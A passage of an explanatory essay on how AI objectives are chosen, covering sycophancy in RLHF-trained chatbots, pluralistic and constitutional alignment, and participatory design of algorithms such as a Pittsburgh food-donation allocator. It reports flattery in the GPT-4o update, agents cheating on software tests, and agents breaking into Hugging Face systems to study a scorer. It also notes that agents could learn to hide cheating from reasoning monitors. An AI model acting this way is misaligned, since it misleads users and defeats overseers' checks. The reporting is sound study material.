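The honest answer still scores higher on the primary signal by the same margin, but a 30 per cent weight on the buttons is enough to reverse the result.

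OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, staff could see that something was wrong, and they changed the model's standing instructions that night. They began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. The automated tests gave good results, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but none of the tests specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the users' response over the testers' impressions, and later described this decision as the wrong call.

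The user trial was a weak check because it relied on ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. A model trained to win people's approval should do well on a test of whether people approve of it. Testing the school's model on held-back records had the same weakness.

OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even when its metrics look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, introduce an opt-in trial phase for users, and announce even subtle updates. These promises concern the checks before a launch more than the reward. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also promised to refine its training to steer the model away from sycophancy.

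This is the company's early assessment of its own mistake. It gives no figures for the buttons' effect, so outsiders cannot separate it from the effects of the other changes.

### Do raters reward flattery?

The simplest explanation of sycophancy is that raters like it, but the evidence is mixed. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three public collections of human comparisons, using an automated judge to score how far each answer agreed with the user. The judge matched the majority of human reviewers on 92 per cent of a sample of 299 answers.

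| Dataset | Preferred answer was more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Many of the users' claims were true, and agreeing with a true claim is not sycophancy, so the cases in which users were wrong are more revealing. When users made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, the gap was 23.4 points in favour of agreement on Chatbot Arena, but 2.3 points against it in Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena relies on its own users' votes, while Community Alignment recruited people in five countries to study differences in values. The preference for flattery therefore seems to depend on who the raters are and what developers ask them to do.

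Bhattacharjee and colleagues, who work or used to work at Meta, rightly conclude that the data weaken the simple explanation, but a weak preference can still have a strong effect once a system optimises for it. Leaving out ties, the more agreeable answer won 59 per cent of the Chatbot Arena comparisons, which corresponds to a reward 0.36 points higher. With a KL penalty of strength λ, the best strategy is to multiply each answer's original probability by e^(r/λ), where r is its reward, and rescale. If two answers were equally likely at first and differ only in how agreeable they are, the trained model gives the more agreeable one 59 per cent of the time when λ is 1, matching the raters' preference, and 97 per cent of the time when λ is 0.1.

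Real answers differ in many other ways, which will often matter more. But the calculation explains how a chatbot can flatter people far more consistently than its raters asked for. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses how comparisons lead to a biased reward and how that reward then affects the model's behaviour. It proposes preventing training from increasing the model's agreement with the user's stance, while otherwise keeping the model as close as possible to the one that ordinary training would produce.

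Sycophancy's effects on users are a reason to want such a constraint. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 leading models and found that they affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did, even when users described deception or something illegal. In three experiments with 2,405 participants, people were less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and repair it after a single conversation with a sycophantic model.

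In one of these experiments, described in the 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 800 people recalled a real quarrel and discussed it for eight rounds with a chatbot that was either sycophantic or not. Those who used the sycophantic version rated themselves 25 per cent more in the right and were 10 per cent less willing to make amends. They also rated its answers 9 per cent higher for quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. A developer who relied on any of these last three ratings would have chosen the sycophantic version.

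The experiment measured people's intentions immediately after the conversation, not whether they went on to apologise. The researchers also heard only one side of each quarrel, so some participants may have been right to feel justified. According to *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), other research found that agreeable models made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and led them to rate themselves as more intelligent and empathetic. Users in that research also preferred the sycophantic answers.

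### Score-seeking in agents

Developers also train models on automated checks, such as whether a computer program passes its tests. Flattery does not affect these checks, but a model can still find ways to pass them without doing the task. The risk is greatest for *agents*, AI systems that use tools to carry out long tasks with little supervision.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June 2026. METR (2026) counts a model as cheating when it exploits faults in the test or uses a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task as intended. Using its usual setup for agents, METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested.

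The cheating made the test results hard to interpret. METR estimates the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model can complete half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. Leaving out the affected attempts gave 71 hours, with a range from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR does not consider any of these figures robust.

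A more serious case followed in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents seemed to have done this mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked.

Neither report establishes which part of the training produced this behaviour, and METR notes that the wording of instructions can affect how much a model cheats. OpenAI had to approve the June report before publication, although METR says this did not change its conclusions. Still, the reports are evidence that score-seeking also occurs outside simulated grids.

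Developers can often read an agent's written reasoning, and when it reveals cheating, they may be tempted to train the agent not to write about cheating. The agent might then learn to cheat without mentioning it. METR considers it a good sign that OpenAI does not train against this reasoning, and says it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer faults, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

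### Protecting the worst-off raters

Several alternatives to a single reward are meant to handle disagreement between raters. Chakraborty and colleagues argued in 2024 that RLHF may follow the preferences of a majority group and ignore those of a minority. Their method, MaxMin-RLHF, estimates a separate reward for each group of raters and trains the model to raise the lowest of these rewards. In the example with two answers, X gives the minority a reward of 0, while Y gives the majority 0.9 and the minority 1, so the method selects Y.

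Like the Rawlsian welfare function, this method can let a very small group decide the outcome. Suppose 99 per cent of raters value one answer at 0.9 and the rest value it at 0.3, while everyone values a bland alternative at 0.4. Max-min selects the bland answer and lowers the average value from 0.89 to 0.4. Siththaranjan and colleagues similarly warn that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

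Developers also need to know which groups exist, but the company in the Pell Grant example had not recorded its customers' incomes. The Bradley–Terry model determines only the differences between scores within each group, so finding the group with the lowest reward requires putting all groups on a common scale. This is the old problem of comparing different people's well-being.

A reward model can instead estimate how much raters disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained one to predict a range of scores for each answer. They tested this approach on the HH-RLHF comparisons, in which some raters judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. They measured how often each reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one on requests designed to trick chatbots.

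| Training data and method | Preferred the harmful answer | Agreed with raters about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only, single score | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only, single score | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, low end of a range of scores | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Ranking answers by the low end of their range nearly halved the first figure for a model trained on both kinds of data, but lowered its helpfulness by 2 points. An answer that some raters would love and others would consider dangerous has a wide range, so it ranks lower. This method would also lower the rank of an answer that is merely controversial.

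### Different answers for different people

Methods for *pluralistic alignment* try to preserve differences between people. Sorensen and colleagues described three versions in 2024. A model can present the range of reasonable views, let users steer it towards a particular perspective, or give each answer as often as people in the population would.

In the example, matching the population means giving X 60 per cent of the time and Y 40 per cent, for an average value of 0.74. That is better than always giving X but worse than always giving Y, and the minority gets an average of only 0.4. Proportions that are fair in an opinion survey can be a bad basis for answering an individual's question.

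If the chatbot gave X to the people who prefer it and Y to the others, everyone would get an answer worth 1. OpenAI noted after the GPT-4o episode that, with 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, one default could not capture every preference. But a chatbot with information about someone's preferences can flatter them better. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a profile of the user just before a question, inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 percentage points. It also rose when they first gave the models a conversation with somebody else, so removing the profile would not remove the whole effect.

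### Written principles and standards

Developers can also replace some of the ratings with written principles. In *Constitutional AI*, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model compares answers according to a list of principles, and its judgements replace human comparisons about harmlessness. People can help to write the list, and they can read it and argue about it, which they cannot do with the parameters of a reward model.

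But somebody or something still has to apply the principles. Zhou and colleagues point out that principles need interpretation in context, a way to resolve conflicts, and a way to make changes after failures. For a chatbot, a principle such as "be supportive" could mean praising the bad business plan or saving its author from bankruptcy.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested what happens when an automated judge interprets such values. They chose 20 values that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophancy, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. They trained a small language model on grading instructions that either emphasised or suppressed each value. Emphasising the values raised inappropriate agreement by about 3 percentage points compared with suppressing them. Values picked at random had effects in both directions, so the warning applies only to certain principles.

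In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object more broadly to treating preferences as the target, however well a system measures or combines them. They argue that preferences leave out much of what people mean by their values, and that some values may be impossible to compare on one scale. They propose that an AI system should instead meet standards suited to its social role, such as general assistant, and that the people affected should agree on those standards.

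We judge many professionals by more than whether their clients are satisfied. A patient may prefer to hear that a lump is harmless, but a doctor who says so without examining it has failed, even if the patient is pleased. The GPT-4o update failed in a similar way, and it would have fallen short of a standard of honesty even while users were giving it a thumbs-up.

Defenders of preferences can reply that the patient would prefer the truth on reflection, so the mistake was to record the wrong preference. They can also ask how the people affected would agree on standards, since those who disagree about answers may well disagree about standards too. A developer training a model to meet a standard would still need a way to score its answers. If raters or an automated judge supplied the scores, the model would learn to get high scores, and it could again do so without meeting the standard.

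## Who sets the objective, and how others can take part

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that the people affected by an AI system should agree on the standards it must meet. In many organisations those people have no say. Staff choose the objective while trying to get a project to work, and they may change it several times before anyone outside the team hears about it.

### How a company arrived at a credit score of 500

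In *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, Passi and Barocas (2019) studied one such choice at a large American e-commerce and media company, where one of them worked as a data scientist for six months in 2017 and conducted more than 50 interviews. One of the company's subsidiaries, which they call CarCorp, collects the details of people who want to buy a car on credit but have a low credit score or a short credit history. It sells these details, known as leads, to car dealers.

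A manager wanted to "improve the quality" of the leads so that dealers would keep buying them. Nobody could measure quality directly, so the staff replaced it step by step:

| What they wanted to know | What they used instead | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Is this a good lead? | Whether a dealer would finance the person | Everyone agreed that a good lead brings the dealer business |
| Would this dealer finance the person? | The dealer's past decisions | Each dealer had its own approval process |
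| What would the dealer's past decisions predict? | Whether the person's credit score was above 500 | Few dealers shared their decisions, and market research suggested that 500 was the crucial threshold |

CarCorp had credit scores for only about a tenth of its leads, and only as ranges. Its suppliers used different ranges, which made the data hard to combine. A single threshold made this easier by reducing the task to sorting people into two classes. But many people scored between 476 and 525, and for them the best model did little better than chance. The team considered buying more data but could not tell in advance whether it would help. Two months later the company halted the project.

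The last step in the table would have changed who got help. Suppose a woman has a score of 480, and one dealer has often financed people like her. A system that matched leads to dealers would send her details to that dealer, while a system that looked for scores above 500 would discard them. But if the dealer habitually refused people from certain neighbourhoods, the matching system would learn to do the same, and the threshold system might push the dealer to consider people it had previously ignored. Passi and Barocas say that the better system depends on whether we care more about increasing people's chances of a loan or about countering dealers' existing biases. CarCorp's staff never explicitly debated this, and the cost and availability of data influenced their choice much more.

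This is a detailed account of one project that never launched. Passi and Barocas saw similar dynamics in the company's other projects, but they spent six months at only one firm, so their study can't show how common these dynamics are elsewhere. The case does show a weakness of ethical review that takes place only at the start. A reviewer would probably have approved the aim of improving lead quality, and would never have seen the threshold of 500.

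In other cases the aim itself is contentious. Passi and Barocas describe American universities that predict how large a discount would persuade each applicant to enrol. With $20,000 a year, a university could give one poor student a full scholarship, or it could give $5,000 each to four wealthier students who would otherwise go elsewhere and collect the remaining $15,000 from each. Over four years the second plan brings in $240,000. A more accurate model would only help the university find those four students.

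### What influential research counts as success

Developers also take their ideas of success from published research. In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021) studied the 100 most cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They annotated more than 3,500 sentences from the papers' abstracts, introductions, discussions and conclusions, marking every property that a sentence presented as desirable. They began with a list of ethical principles and user rights, and added other values as they found them.

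Performance was the most common value, appearing in 96 per cent of the papers. Next came generalisation (89 per cent), building on past work (88), quantitative evidence (85), efficiency (84) and novelty (77). None of the papers mentioned autonomy, justice or respect for persons, although the researchers were looking for such values. They also recorded whether each paper connected its work to a need in society:

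| Treatment of societal need | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Does not mention one | 68% |
| Mentions one without justifying the connection | 17% |
| Justifies the connection to some extent | 11% |
| Justifies it rigorously | 4% |

Only one paper discussed possible negative effects, and one more mentioned them.

Performance nearly always meant the average number of correct predictions, with every case counting equally. Suppose a dataset has 900 people from one group and 100 from another. A model that is right for 98 per cent of the first group and 80 per cent of the second averages 96.2 per cent, so it would score higher than a model that is right for 95 per cent of both. A researcher might have good reasons to prefer either model, but Birhane and colleagues found no discussion of the choice in the papers they read.

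Two researchers independently annotated 40 per cent of the papers and agreed on the values in 87 per cent of cases. This figure overstates the reliability of the annotations, because most of the 75 possible values are absent from any given sentence and annotators would usually agree on that by chance. Corrected for chance, agreement on values was 0.45, where 1 is perfect. The annotations of societal need and negative effects were more reliable, at 0.60 and 0.79.

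The percentages describe what authors wrote, and conference papers are short. A paper that proves how fast an algorithm converges may contain little discussion of society and could still be useful to a hospital. Highly cited papers may also be unusually general, since many researchers have to find a use for them. The sample ends in 2019, so it doesn't show whether later papers discuss harms more.

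Birhane and colleagues go further and argue that researchers apply these values in ways that favour people who are already powerful. Their best evidence is that, of the papers that presented efficiency as a merit, only 15 per cent presented needing few resources as one, and none gave evidence that efficiency would help people who have little computing power. Several described efficiency as a way to train larger models. A method that needs less computing power can still help a small laboratory, whether or not its inventors intended it to. Birhane and colleagues also found that the share of papers with an author at a company rose from 24 per cent in 2008–09 to 55 per cent in 2018–19. The share with an author at one of the largest technology companies rose from 13 to 47 per cent.

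### Who has a claim to decide

Developers know best what a system can do. CarCorp's business staff wanted to match leads with dealers, but learned from the data scientists that the records did not contain enough data. A court can also hold a company responsible for its product, which it could hardly do with a thousand people who answered a survey. But developers can have technical skill without knowing what people need. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes software that Boston planned to use to set school start times. Its designers were trying to reduce racial disparities but overlooked constraints that mattered to the people affected. The community objected, and the city did not adopt the software.

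Elected bodies have the authority to settle conflicts between people who will never agree, and voters can remove them. Their claim to set the objective is strongest when a system uses public power, for instance to detain people or cut their benefits. However, laws use words such as "need" and "risk", and somebody has to turn those words into a label. The European rules on social media feeds require platforms to disclose their main ranking criteria and assess risks, but leave the choice of objective to the company. A company with users in a hundred countries also doesn't answer to any single legislature.

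Users are well placed to decide things that mainly affect themselves, such as how blunt a chatbot should be, but less so when they compete for the same thing, as the 100 applicants for tutoring do. The user of a system is also often not the person whose life it changes. When a bank uses a system to score loan applications, for example, the bank is the user, but the scores affect the applicants.

The people affected could also help set the objective, since they bear the consequences and often know things that nobody has recorded. Lee and colleagues cite research suggesting that people trust a service more, and are keener to use it, if they helped to create it. But it can be hard to decide who is affected. A food bank's algorithm affects the people who eat the food, as well as drivers, shops and the charities that lose out. The people affected are not necessarily impartial either, since most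 parents would favour the rule that gives their own child a place.

Several groups can share the decision. A city council could set the aim and forbid certain inputs, the people affected could decide how to weigh the competing considerations, and developers could report which targets the data will support. Developers may discover what is feasible only after months of work, so the people they consulted at the beginning would then need a second chance to comment.

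### Food donations in Pittsburgh

Lee and colleagues tried to give people direct control over an algorithm that affected them. They worked for a year with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity whose volunteers drive surplus food from shops and other donors to organisations such as shelters and food pantries. On a busy day each dispatcher had to place more than 100 donations, and dispatchers often chose whichever organisation was convenient. As a result, 20 per cent of the organisations received 70 per cent of the donations.

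The charity wanted software to recommend recipients, but sending more food to poorer areas could mean longer drives. To settle the trade-off, the researchers recruited three of the charity's staff, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers and six donors. (One of the six volunteers was a couple who took part together.)

Each participant first answered 40 to 50 questions about pairs of imaginary recipients. One recipient might be ten minutes away in an area where 10 per cent of people are poor, and the other 40 minutes away in an area where 40 per cent are. The recipients also differed in size, local income, access to fresh food and how recently they had received a donation, among other things. From these answers the researchers trained a separate model for each person:

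score of a recipient = β₁ × travel time + β₂ × poverty rate + β₃ × weeks since last donation + …

The β terms are the weights that best explain the person's choices. The procedure resembles training a reward model, except that each person gets their own model.

Participants could then write a scoring rule by hand, giving points to each factor. The researchers tested the trained model and the handwritten rule on 50 new comparisons, showed participants where the two differed, and asked which represented them better without revealing which was which. Of the 15 people who reached this stage, ten chose the trained model and five chose their own rule.

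One man chose the rule he had written over a model trained on his answers to comparisons, although the rule predicted only 76 per cent of his answers and the model predicted 90 per cent. He trusted principles more than his reactions to individual cases. A staff member chose the trained model. Her written rule emphasised income and poverty, but her answers emphasised travel time, and she decided that the model was closer to what mattered in practice. It isn't obvious whether the rule or the model better represents a person's real opinion, so an organiser who offers only one method partly determines the result.

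For every donation, each person's model ranks the possible recipients, and a Borda count combines the rankings. Nearly all the participants thought that some groups should have more influence than others. The researchers averaged their suggestions and divided each group's votes equally among its members:

| Group | Members | Votes out of 100 | Votes per member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity staff | 3 | 46 | 15.3 |
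| Recipient organisations | 8 | 24 | 3.0 |
| Volunteers | 6 | 19 | 3.2 |
| Donors | 6 | 11 | 1.8 |

One member of staff therefore has as much influence as five people from recipient organisations. The participants chose this weighting because the staff know the whole operation. But it gives the charity nearly half the votes, and the staff's models tended to put much more weight on travel time and the date of the last donation than on anything else. One volunteer noticed that these models gave little weight to poverty and access to food. She still considered the algorithm fair but trusted the charity less. A staff member found that volunteers cared less about driving time than she had assumed.

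The researchers ran the finished algorithm on 1,760 past donations from March to August 2018 and compared its choices with the dispatchers'. The Gini index in the table measures inequality between organisations, from 0 if all receive the same number of donations to 100 if one receives everything.

| Measure | Dispatchers | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index | 68 | 42 |
| Share of donations going to the half of organisations that received least | About 5% | About 20% |
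| Median poverty rate where the food went | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The algorithm did better on every measure, so the feared trade-off between fairness and distance did not appear, perhaps only because overworked dispatchers had been far from the Pareto frontier. *WeBuildAI* also reports that choosing recipients at random would have given a Gini index of 32, lower than the algorithm's. Much of the gain in equality therefore came from no longer relying on dispatchers' habits. The participants' views mattered more for sending food to poorer areas, which random choice would not do.

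The comparison also does not isolate the effect of participation. The researchers did not test a second algorithm with weights chosen by developers alone, which might have performed just as well. The test used old records, whereas in real use a dispatcher would choose from the algorithm's top twelve recommendations, and an organisation might turn the food down.

Nobody in the study took part as someone who eats the donated food. Lee and colleagues explain that these people usually don't know how the food reaches them, and that the charity had no contact details for them, for privacy reasons. Staff from the recipient organisations spoke for them. These staff presumably know their clients' needs well, but each also has an interest in getting food for their own organisation. All but one of the participants were white. The researchers attribute this to relying on volunteers, and planned to recruit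 people from minorities next.

### Preferences about the whole outcome

What people want for themselves can differ from what they consider fair. In *Participatory Algorithmic Management*, Lee, Nigam and colleagues (2021) asked 25 shift workers and three managers about software that schedules work. The workers' preferences about their own hours varied widely, but they agreed more on how a manager should treat staff fairly.

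Most systems that allocate resources ask participants only how much they value the items on offer. Shirali, Finocchiaro and Abebe (2024) point out in *Participatory Objective Design via Preference Elicitation* that a central planner usually sets the objective, such as maximising total welfare.

Asking people how much they value something can leave out how they think it should be shared. In an invented example, a council has 12 hours of home care to divide between Ann and Bill, and asks each how much an hour is worth to them. Ann says 3 points and Bill says 2. The council gets the highest total, 36 points, by giving all 12 hours to Ann. Six hours each would give only 30 points. Ann and Bill might both consider the equal split fairer, but the council's form has no space for them to say so.

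Asking people about the whole outcome would let them change the objective as well as the inputs, but it would also give them a new way to serve their own interests. Ann, for example, might support maximising the total because that rule favours her. One safeguard is to ask before people know which rule will favour them, although in a small town they may well be able to guess.

### Years of life and American kidneys

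Public objections can also change an objective after experts have written it. David Robinson's book *Voices in the Code* (2022) tells the history of the proposed kidney score that Wang and colleagues mention.

In 2007 the committee in charge of American kidney policy presented a plan that relied heavily on the years of life a patient would gain:

years gained = expected survival with a transplant − expected survival without one

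Suppose a kidney transplant would extend a 30-year-old's remaining life from 20 years to 40, a gain of 20, and a 65-year-old's from 7 to 14, a gain of 7. Maximising the total years gained is a reasonable aim when there are too few kidneys, but it would rarely put patients like the 65-year-old first. Patients and others objected that this was unfair to older people.

The policy that took effect in 2014 gives expected survival a smaller role. The fifth of patients likely to live longest after a transplant get priority for the fifth of kidneys likely to last longest. Waiting time counts for much more in allocating the rest, and it runs from the day a patient starts dialysis, even if a doctor was slow to put them on the list. This policy probably saves fewer years of life than the original plan would have. Over about seven years, the public process changed the goal rather than finding a better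 way to reach it.

### Public rules for chatbots

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked about 1,000 Americans which rules a chatbot should follow. Participants could vote on other people's suggestions or add their own. According to *C3AI* (2025), the researchers selected statements based on the votes, grouped and rewrote them by hand as principles, then trained a model on the result. This is a version of the Constitutional AI method that uses principles drawn from the public instead of the company's own.

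According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), the public's model performed as well as or better than one trained on Anthropic's own principles. This answers a common worry that ordinary people's rules would make a worse product. It is weaker evidence that the model does what the public asked, because a model can score well on general tests while ignoring a particular principle. *C3AI* notes that earlier research had not investigated how far such models follow specific principles.

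The rewriting step also gave the researchers some discretion. Suppose participants vote for "The AI should not take sides" and "The AI should correct false claims". The votes do not settle what the chatbot should do when one political side makes a false claim, so someone has to decide. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* raises a different concern, that principles chosen by most participants would govern everybody. Organisers could require support from every large opinion group, as bridging-based ranking does, but then any of those groups could block a rule that protects another.

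OpenAI started from a finished document, its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports on a survey of more than 1,000 people around the world. The company compared their views with the Model Spec, found that they largely agreed with it, and made some changes where they did not. According to Longterm Wiki's summary, OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposals, then adopted some, deferred others, and set the rest aside on grounds of principle or feasibility. The company also released the data, so outsiders can look for disagreements it missed.

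Agreement with an existing document is weaker evidence than it may seem. People who consider a rule acceptable might have written a different one, or wanted rules on subjects the document doesn't cover. The sample was also small for its purpose. A random sample of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, but if 20 of them live in one country, the margin for that country is about 22 points. Any view held mainly in that country would be almost impossible to detect.

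In both exercises the company kept the final say. It chose whom to ask, what to ask and which answers to act on, and it could change the rules again the following month. This was still better than asking nobody, but chatbot users have nothing like the public policy on kidney allocation, which binds hospitals and which citizens can point to even when they lose an argument about it.

### Consultation without control

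In 2020 Mona Sloane and colleagues warned against "participation-washing", in which an organisation involves people mainly to make a project look legitimate. They also pointed out that taking part is work that people often do without recognition or pay. Lee and colleagues paid their participants $10 an hour. Someone who completed all four individual sessions, each about an hour long, probably earned less than $50 for helping to design the charity's main decision procedure.

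Paying participants properly would address the complaint about unpaid work, but not the complaint about being ignored, because an organisation can ignore a well-paid adviser as easily as an unpaid one. Amsterdam's Participation Council called for an end to the city's welfare experiment, but the city removed some variables and carried on. A better test of participation is whether it can produce a result that the organiser did not want. An organisation could commit itself in advance by publishing which decisions are open and promising a written reason for every proposal it rejects. Some matters, such as legal duties, will have to stay closed, but participants would at least know which ones before agreeing to take part.

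The way organisers ask can limit participation too. Robertson and Salehi (2020), in *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?*, examine algorithms that assign children to schools by their families' preferences, and argue that satisfying individual preferences can hold back progress towards social justice. Suppose a city has two schools with 100 places each. The eastern school has better teachers, but no bus runs there from the west, so the 100 western families rank their local school first. Everyone gets their first choice, and the algorithm scores perfectly. The western families need a bus or better teachers, but they can't ask for either by ranking the two schools.

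Robertson and Salehi still regard preferences as a useful signal, and want to add more expressive forms of democratic participation. Feffer, Skirpan and colleagues (2023), in *From Preference Elicitation to Participatory ML*, similarly question whether collecting preferences amounts to participatory design, and propose ten dimensions for evaluating participation. Open meetings would have let the western families mention the bus. But such meetings favour confident speakers with a free evening, whereas a form takes ten minutes.

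Most people can judge technical choices better than some critics assume if they are shown a concrete comparison. *FairTargetSim* (2024) presents a hiring simulator in which the user defines a good employee in two ways, using data from real psychometric tests. The software trains a model on each definition and shows how the models differ in fairness and performance. A manager who has never heard of a target variable can see that far fewer women would be shortlisted under one definition. If CarCorp had shown borrowers a comparison like this, they could have formed an opinion about the threshold of 500 without knowing how to train a model.

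Unrepresentative samples are easier to fix in principle. Organisers can draw people at random, recruit more from groups that rarely volunteer, and cover participants' costs. But a representative sample of a whole population may contain almost nobody who depends on the system. A random sample of 1,000 American adults, for example, would probably include nobody waiting for a kidney. Giving the people affected a fair hearing can therefore require a different sample from one that represents the public.

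### Why votes do not settle everything

Even with the right people in the room, someone has to combine their answers. Suppose parents, teachers and pupils each have one vote on what the tutoring programme should aim for:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parents | Test scores | Helping poorer pupils | Enjoyment of reading |
| Teachers | Helping poorer pupils | Enjoyment of reading | Test scores |
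| Pupils | Enjoyment of reading | Test scores | Helping poorer pupils |

Test scores beat helping poorer pupils by two votes to one, helping poorer pupils beats reading by two to one, and reading beats test scores by two to one, so no aim beats both of the others. If the school holds two votes, with the winner of the first facing the remaining aim, whichever aim is left out of the first vote will win. A head teacher who wants to maximise test scores can therefore leave them until the second vote, let everyone vote, follow the majority each time and still get that objective.

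The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that this problem has no general solution. His theorem concerns rules that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into one collective ranking. No such rule can satisfy all of these conditions:

- If everyone prefers X to Y, the collective ranking puts X above Y.
- The collective order of X and Y depends only on how individuals rank those two.
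- No single person's preferences always prevail.

The Borda count does not meet the second condition, which is why adding a third answer could reverse the order of two others when raters compared a chatbot's responses. Similarly, adding a food pantry to the Pittsburgh charity's list could change which of two existing ones ranks higher, even if no participant has changed their mind about either.

The theorem does not imply that every rule is equally bad. Cycles like the school's cannot arise if everyone's opinions fall along a single line, for instance when people disagree only about how far a volunteer should drive and each prefers distances closer to their own ideal. Organisers can also ask for scores instead of rankings, in which case Arrow's theorem no longer applies. But they then have to assume that one person's 7 out of 10 means the same as another's, and welfare functions have the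 same difficulty.

The theorem does not justify leaving the choice to developers either. A single developer with several criteria can also have circular preferences, like the person choosing between Princeton, Stanford and Yale. Vincent Conitzer and colleagues argued in 2024 that AI developers should use the theory of voting to decide whom to ask, what to ask them and how to combine the answers. A school can use the theory to learn which faults each voting rule has. Choosing which faults to accept is another decision about values, and the school should make it before anyone knows who will win.

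### Deciding not to build

Most participatory methods assume the organisation will build something. The participants in Pittsburgh chose between two recipients, and the American participants voted on rules for a chatbot. Someone who thinks no algorithm should do the job can refuse to take part, but then the result reflects only the views of those who stayed.

Organisers could start by asking whether to build the system at all, since the answer would matter most before anyone has spent much money. Passi and Barocas quote earlier work warning that teams make many decisions about the problem quickly, before they know whether the project will succeed, and rarely revisit them. CarCorp abandoned its project because the model was inaccurate. If the model had been able to predict credit scores, nothing in the process would have prompted anyone to ask whether people with scores below 500 should be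 dropped from the dealers' lists.

Refusing an algorithm has drawbacks too, because the decisions still have to be made. Without the algorithm, Pittsburgh's dispatchers might have gone on sending 70 per cent of the food to 20 per cent of the organisations. Voters would need to know that, and to know about simpler remedies. For example, the charity could have given its dispatchers a list of organisations that had received nothing for a month and asked them to call those first.
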